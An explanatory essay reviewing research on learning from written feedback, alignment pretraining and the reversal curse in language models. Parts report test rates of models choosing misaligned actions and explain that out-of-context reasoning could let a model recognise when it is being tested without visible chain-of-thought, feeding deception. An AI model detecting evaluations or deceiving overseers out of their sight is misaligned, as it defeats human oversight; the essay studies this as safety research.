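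LessWrong also reviews older posts each year. One reviewer, who had been mildly favourable in 2023, came to value the post more after thinking about conflicts between goals learned in pretraining and goals introduced later. The reviewer estimated a 1 in 5,000 chance that the post's general ideas would prove necessary for human flourishing.

### Learning from written feedback

ILF starts with an answer that a model has already written. Suppose someone writes on Reddit that a flatmate has moved out owing two months' rent, and asks whether to tell the landlord. A model summarises this as "My flatmate moved out and I don't know what to do." A person comments that the summary leaves out the unpaid rent. Given the post, the summary and the comment, a model then writes several new versions. A model picks the one that best incorporates the comment, which might be "My flatmate left owing two months'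 rent. Should I tell the landlord?" Developers then finetune the original model to produce that version from the post alone, so it has to learn to include such facts without being told.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) first tested whether models could follow feedback. They asked GPT-3 models of different sizes to remove specific offensive words from a sentence. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, got the sentence exactly right 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.2 per cent for the next largest. The team then collected feedback on 5,000 summaries of Reddit posts and asked people to compare summaries produced by several methods with summaries written by hired annotators.

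| Method | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 finetuned on that model's summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 finetuned on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 finetuned with one round of ILF | 31.3% |
| The ILF model with best-of-64 sampling | 50.8% |

In best-of-64 sampling, the model writes 64 summaries and a reward model trained on human comparisons picks one. This method beat ILF when applied to the instruction-tuned model without further finetuning, though it requires 64 attempts per summary. Combining the two methods did best, which suggests that written comments and comparisons teach a model different things. ILF's lead over training on human summaries is only 2.4 points, and each method's score has a standard error of 1.7, although ILF was also ahead with smaller datasets.

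According to the post, feedback was the main reason for the improvement. The summarisation results support this less clearly. People preferred a rewritten summary to the original 59.4 per cent of the time even when the model had received no feedback. Feedback raised this to 63.9 per cent, and picking the best of five rewrites raised it to 69.1. About half of that last figure's gain over an even split came from asking for a second attempt. Feedback mattered more for fixing the specific fault. It raised the share of rewrites that dealt with the most important point from 30.8 to 49.6 per cent, and selection raised it to 57.4.

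*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), the second ILF paper, applied the method to programming, where unit tests can pick out the corrected programs that work. According to the post, ILF did better than finetuning on the dataset's own correct solutions or on programs written by people. Training a model specifically to make corrections tripled its success at using feedback. Human feedback also worked better than feedback from InstructGPT, which sometimes praised code that didn't work.

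### Richer feedback and its risks

A comparison between two answers conveys at most one bit and doesn't explain why one was better, while written criticism can identify the fault. Scheurer, Korbak and colleagues argue that criticism therefore makes a model less likely to learn the wrong lesson, which seems right when the critic understands the fault. They concede that ILF shares a problem with RLHF, since people can't write useful criticism of an answer they can't judge.

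Korbak and his co-authors also present imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) as a form of process supervision, which guides how a model works rather than only rewarding the result. People could comment on each step of an argument or a piece of research. The summarisation experiment doesn't test this, because people commented only on finished summaries. A commenter asked whether optimising hard for the version that best incorporates the feedback would eventually produce nonsense, as optimising hard for reward does. The experiment chose among only five versions, which is too little optimisation to answer that question.

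Scheurer and colleagues show that ILF can also be derived as Bayesian inference, which links it in theory to Korbak's essay. In practice, ILF moved GPT-3 further from its original distribution than finetuning on human summaries did, measured by KL divergence in either direction, though they had expected the opposite. Training by prediction therefore doesn't by itself keep a model close to its original distribution.

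ILF also gives up one of the advantages claimed for PHF, because the model's own drafts shape its later training data. The post acknowledges that because the refinements are machine-written, ILF inherits the risk that a predictor will write as a misaligned AI would. It suggests asking for refinements that look as human as possible and ranking them by how likely a person is to have written them. A machine would still have written the text, though, and the post accepts that the risk would remain.

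### What happened to the two ideas

*Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), which combines the ILF papers, concludes that training on written feedback works better than training on demonstrations alone and needs fewer examples. This supports the claim that feedback is informative, but it doesn't settle whether ILF could replace RLHF, which learns from comparisons. Anthropic's Constitutional AI had already used a round of ILF as its first step, with a model writing the criticism, and followed it with RL. Using a model removes the main practical obstacle, the need for a person to comment on every answer, but it makes the quality of the model's criticism crucial.

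Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested PHF at a larger scale in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, over 50 times the size of Korbak's, on about 550 billion tokens. They varied the material about AI in the training data and used no tags. They then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action as an AI assistant in thousands of invented situations. The model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI reduced this to 31 per cent. Adding synthetic documents about AIs behaving well, which made up about 1 per cent of the data, reduced it to 9 per cent.

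Many of those documents described situations much like the test questions. But on a separate set of questions with no matching documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent. The effect also lasted through later finetuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the finetuned model with the added documents chose badly 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the ordinary one. Scores on capability tests fell by at most 4 percentage points on average. This is good evidence for the 2023 view that pretraining can shape a model's later conduct, at least as measured by multiple-choice answers.

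The results give less support to the Fresh Start Hypothesis, the idea that bad lessons learned early are especially hard to undo. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. Models that had read extra stories about misaligned AI ended up less misaligned after finetuning than models trained on ordinary data, possibly because finetuning can more easily target behaviour the model already represents clearly. That finding fits Korbak's case for keeping bad text in the data, but it doesn't fit the Fresh Start Hypothesis.

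Tice and colleagues also give some support to the worry about predicting misaligned AI. Their models seem to pick up expectations about how an AI behaves and then act on them. The evidence is stronger for good examples than for bad ones. Extra documents about misaligned AI raised the misalignment rate from 45 to 51 per cent on matching questions and did not change it on the others.

Anthropic now trains Claude on synthetic documents in line with its written principles, then on high-quality answers to difficult questions, and then with RL. It found that all three steps reduced misbehaviour in test scenarios unlike the training data. Training on the documents happens after the main pretraining run, so it is later and cheaper than the intervention Korbak proposed, and it supplements RL instead of replacing it. A LessWrong reader pointed out that the RL in Anthropic's experiments was aimed at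 harmlessness. Training a model heavily to be useful could weaken the effect, and the experiments don't show by how much.

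## The reversal curse and what models infer from training data

Conditional training and training on synthetic documents both rely on a model drawing general lessons from text, but models can learn much less than people would expect. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that an LM trained on "A is B" can often say what A is but fails to produce A when asked about B.

The forum post of 23 September 2023 presents a team's work, to which Korbak made a small contribution. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland discovered the effect, and Lukas Berglund designed two of the three experiments. Korbak helped design two figures and build infrastructure, and commented on the text and code. His co-authors replied to comments on the post, but Korbak's comment history as of November 2025 shows none from him there. Berglund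 and colleagues published the paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

### The experiments

The team used GPT-4 to invent people and descriptions, producing facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". It paired the names and descriptions at random, which, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains, avoids conflict with anything in the pretraining data. Thirty facts always had the name first, another 30 always had the description first, and each appeared in 30 paraphrases. After finetuning GPT-3 on these sentences, the team asked about the facts in new wordings and in both directions. The largest model scored as follows:

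| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 per cent figure is partly due to exact-match scoring, since descriptions are harder to reproduce word for word than names.

A model could fail to give the right name and still have become more likely to give it. To check this, the team compared the probabilities that models assigned, given the description, to the right name and to a random name from the finetuning data. Across 12 finetuned models of four sizes, it found no significant difference. The right name was slightly less likely than the random one in 11 of the 12, but all the models shared the same 30 facts, so a quirk of those names could explain this.

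Berglund and colleagues could not remove the effect by varying the training settings or model size, switching from GPT-3 to Llama-1, or adding 30 further facts in both orders so that models could pick up the pattern. A dataset of 40,000 sentences and a different finetuning method did not help either. In another experiment, they trained Llama-1 models on instructions for answering particular questions. The models got over 80 per cent right when the instruction put the question before the answer, and under 7 per cent when it put the answer first.

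One commenter suspected that finetuning caused the failure, and predicted that strong models would reverse facts seen in pretraining. A co-author pointed to work by Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic, who estimated how much individual training examples influence a pretrained model's output. Examples with A before B had far more influence on whether a model produced B after A than examples in the opposite order. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li also trained models from scratch on synthetic data and found that the models completely failed to reverse facts, so finetuning alone can't explain the result.

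### Tom Cruise's mother

The best-known example comes from a test in which the team asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It succeeded 79 per cent of the time. Given the parent and asked for a child, it succeeded 33 per cent of the time, even though the team counted one right answer in ten attempts as a success. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son.

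This is weaker evidence than the results on invented facts. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid discussing private individuals. To check the second possibility, the team tested Llama-1 models without such training and found the same gap. The team also started from famous people and asked the reverse question only about pairs that GPT-4 had already supplied in the forward direction, so the test could not find pairs where GPT-4 could name the child but not the parent.

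A commenter objected that Tom Cruise's mother goes by several names, and a co-author agreed that the example was badly chosen. In a note on the Alignment Forum version, Berglund and colleagues added that GPT-4 sometimes answers correctly with other prompts. They expected it to fail more reliably on less famous people who don't share a surname with their parent, such as the actor Gabriel Macht.

### Recall and reasoning

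The same models reverse a fact easily when it is in the prompt. Given "A is B" and three worked examples, every GPT-3 model, including the smallest, with 350 million parameters, reversed at least 96 per cent of the invented facts. The models can therefore make the inference, but they cannot recall A from B when they learned the fact as "A is B" in training.

A commenter found a way around the reversal curse with GPT-4. When the prompt told it to list famous celebrities and their mothers if it didn't know the answer, it usually named Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The list puts the forward fact, that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, into the model's context, where the model can use it to answer.

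The original abstract of the reversal curse paper called the result "a basic failure of logical deduction". Several readers objected that "A is B" doesn't generally imply "B is A", just as "the apple is red" doesn't imply "red is the apple". The authors replied that each description in their main experiment picks out one person, and that even an uncertain inference should make the right name slightly more probable. One objector accepted that a good model should manage these reversals, but thought it would do so by knowing about composers and chancellors, not by applying a rule about the word "is". A later version of the abstract drops the phrase about logical deduction and adds that models can reverse facts in context. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) avoids the problem by defining the task through inverse relations. For example, it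 tests whether a model trained on "A composed B" can complete "B's composer is".

The rules of probability don't force a model to reverse facts either, because "A is B" and "B is A" are different texts and a model can consistently give them unrelated probabilities. The paper's more careful claim is that models miss a pattern in their data, where documents that state a fact in one order often state it in the other as well.

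### One-way lookup

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, found the result unsurprising. He described how a model might store the fact about Cruise's mother. Early in the network, attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, mark the word "Cruise" as following "Tom". A neuron that responds to this combination then promotes "Mary" as the next word, followed by "Lee" and "Pfeiffer". To answer the reverse question, the model would need another neuron that recognises "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and promotes "Tom". Training on the forward sentence strengthens the first neuron but does nothing to build the second.

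"The Reversal Curse" sketches a similar explanation. An update on "A is B" may add information about B to the model's representation of A. It would make sense to add information about A to the representation of B as well, but the update only improves the prediction of B from A, not of A from B.

Nanda couldn't think of a fix. Another reader asked why developers couldn't reverse some of the training text, since a network doesn't have to be trained to predict only the next word. A third expected this to work but thought it sidestepped the interesting question, which is why training on one order doesn't teach the other. Lukas Berglund, who posts as lberglund, also expected it to work, but said the team was looking for cases where a model infers the reverse without ever seeing B before A in a document, so reversed text wouldn't count as a counterexample.

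The first reader thought this standard was unfair to the models, because nobody knows how people learn facts, and the brain may well rehearse them in both directions. If so, a model trained in both directions would be learning more like people do, and its success shouldn't count as cheating unless theirs does too.

### Does a flaw without a cost matter?

In the longest criticism in the thread, a commenter argued more generally that if a system falls short of some ideal but performs no worse for it, the ideal may just have been a poor one. The commenter said that people rarely ask who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, and that if they started to, the answer would appear in the training data and models would learn it. Storing facts in both directions might also not be worthwhile, because a network would have to learn which of many relations can be reversed.

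One author accepted much of this for facts that many people care about, but not for research, where an important fact may be new, undervalued or misunderstood and so appear only rarely. Another reply was that a model should learn something even from an irreversible relation. From "A mothered B", for example, it could learn that a sentence beginning "B knows" might well continue with A. The experiments found no such association.

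Later work by Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, supports the authors' case. They argue that the problem persists even in models trained on trillions of words, because most facts are rare and more data keeps adding rare facts. How much the problem matters in everyday use is still hard to judge. The critic had predicted that curing it would bring no large gains on ordinary benchmarks. Golovneva and colleagues found better scores on standard tasks when they trained on the same data in both directions, but those models also processed every word twice, which may account for some of the gain.

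Readers also disagreed about whether people have the same trouble. Most people struggle to recite the alphabet backwards. One author guessed that people also learn in one direction but rehearse useful facts both ways, as someone learning Spanish might repeat "casa, house, casa, house". One commenter predicted that more people could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son than Tom Cruise's mother, because an obscure name is easier to recognise than to produce. The paper cites studies in which people recall sequences less well backwards, but its authors knew of no human effect as stark as a score of zero. Those studies mostly concern ordered lists, so they don't show how people would do on facts about composers.

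### The objection to simulated people

Another reader thought the result counted against seeing LMs as simulators of people. On that view, the finetuned model knows who composed *Abyssal Melodies* and is simulating somebody intelligent enough to answer a very simple question, so it should answer. A co-author called this a good point.

Another commenter suggested a way to defend the simulator view. If a thousand people say that A is B and nobody ever says that B is A, a careful imitator might infer that people avoid saying the reverse. The right name would then be less likely than a random one. It was slightly less likely in 11 of the 12 models, but the difference is too small to support the idea.

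The objection is strong against the view that a model has a single store of facts that every simulated character can consult. It is weaker against the predictive-model view that Hubinger and colleagues rely on, because a system can be predicting what a knowledgeable person would write and still predict badly when the question doesn't lead it to the relevant fact. But this does limit what a well-chosen condition can achieve. Telling a model that an expert on film music wrote the next sentence won't make it produce a name if it can recall the relevant fact only when given that name.

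### Why safety researchers cared

One reader asked why anyone should publish research that seemed more useful for making models capable than for making them safe. An author replied that the benefit to understanding outweighed the risk. The author argued that the problem was probably not limiting models much, since nobody had noticed it before, and that developers who wanted to avoid it could already have used models that predict words from the text on both sides.

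The fuller answer was that the team was mapping out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses facts it learned in training that are not in the prompt. Evans (2023), in *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, describes it as drawing conclusions from such facts without chain-of-thought reasoning, the written steps that many models produce before answering. Overseers who read those steps would see no sign of it. For example, a model might combine scattered facts about how developers test AI systems and recognise when it is being tested. That would be a form of situational awareness, which means that a model knows it is a model and whether it is in testing or in use. The author in the thread was also interested in how such inferences might contribute to deception or to goals that nobody intended.

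Korbak's post of 4 September 2023, on measuring situational awareness, reported that models can sometimes act on descriptions in their training data. Korbak and his coauthors finetuned models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one that always answers in German, without any examples of the behaviour. When the prompt put a model in that chatbot's role, it could answer in German. In a harder version, the model had to combine facts from two separate documents, and it managed this only when the training set contained at least ten paraphrases of each fact. One of the researchers said they didn't understand why paraphrases helped. Some paraphrases probably changed the order of the key words, but the researcher doubted that this fully explained the effect.

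Within three weeks, the same group reported that models can act on a description they have only read in training, and that models trained on "A is B" can't infer "B is A". The reader who raised the simulator objection couldn't reconcile the two findings, and the author who replied didn't have a full explanation.

Korbak returned to the subject with Mikita Balesni and Owain Evans in a post on two-hop latent reasoning, published on 11 September 2025. A two-hop question requires combining two facts in sequence, such as who someone's spouse is and where that spouse was born. Models finetuned on two invented facts in separate documents couldn't combine them without writing out the intermediate step, but they could when one fact was invented and the other was real knowledge from pretraining. The three concluded that models can do two-step reasoning silently, and warned that artificial experiments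 can produce misleading failures. That warning also applies to the experiment with invented composers, although the evidence from pretraining makes it less worrying there.

### The reversal curse in 2025 and 2026

Most later fixes train the model to predict in the other direction as well. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in text, reached about 80 per cent accuracy on one reversal task, while Llama scored zero. A new finetuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. Golovneva and colleagues trained on text in both directions but kept names and other chosen phrases intact, so a reversed sentence still contained "Uriah Hawthorne" rather than "Hawthorne Uriah". This did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary training with the same amount of computation.

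Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden words instead of writing from left to right, are less prone to the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* tries to explain why. Researchers have also looked for remedies that keep the usual left-to-right design, as in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026).

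*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines the internals of models trained to predict hidden words. Across four benchmarks, the models learned to reverse a fact only if they had been explicitly trained to predict its first element, A. Even then, they seemed to store the forward and reverse versions as separate entries, with little sign of a single representation that worked in both directions. This fits Nanda's account closely. The fixes add a second lookup, which improves the answers without producing the inference that Berglund and his co-authors had been looking for.

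That finding also bears on a commenter's warning in the 2023 thread that researchers might be wrong to expect a model to have one internal feature for truth or for human happiness, when it could have separate ones for each kind of context. The commenter advised distrusting any safety method that depended on such fragmentation, since more advanced systems would probably know that B is A. Coda-Forno and colleagues' results suggest that a model can pass a reversal test and still be fragmented.

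Questions about celebrities are a weak test of the reversal curse in the strongest current models. Such a model may have seen the fact in both orders during training, looked it up online, or listed candidates in its reasoning and checked each one, as the commenter got GPT-4 to do. A fair test would still need to train the model on invented facts stated in only one order, then have it answer immediately, without written reasoning.
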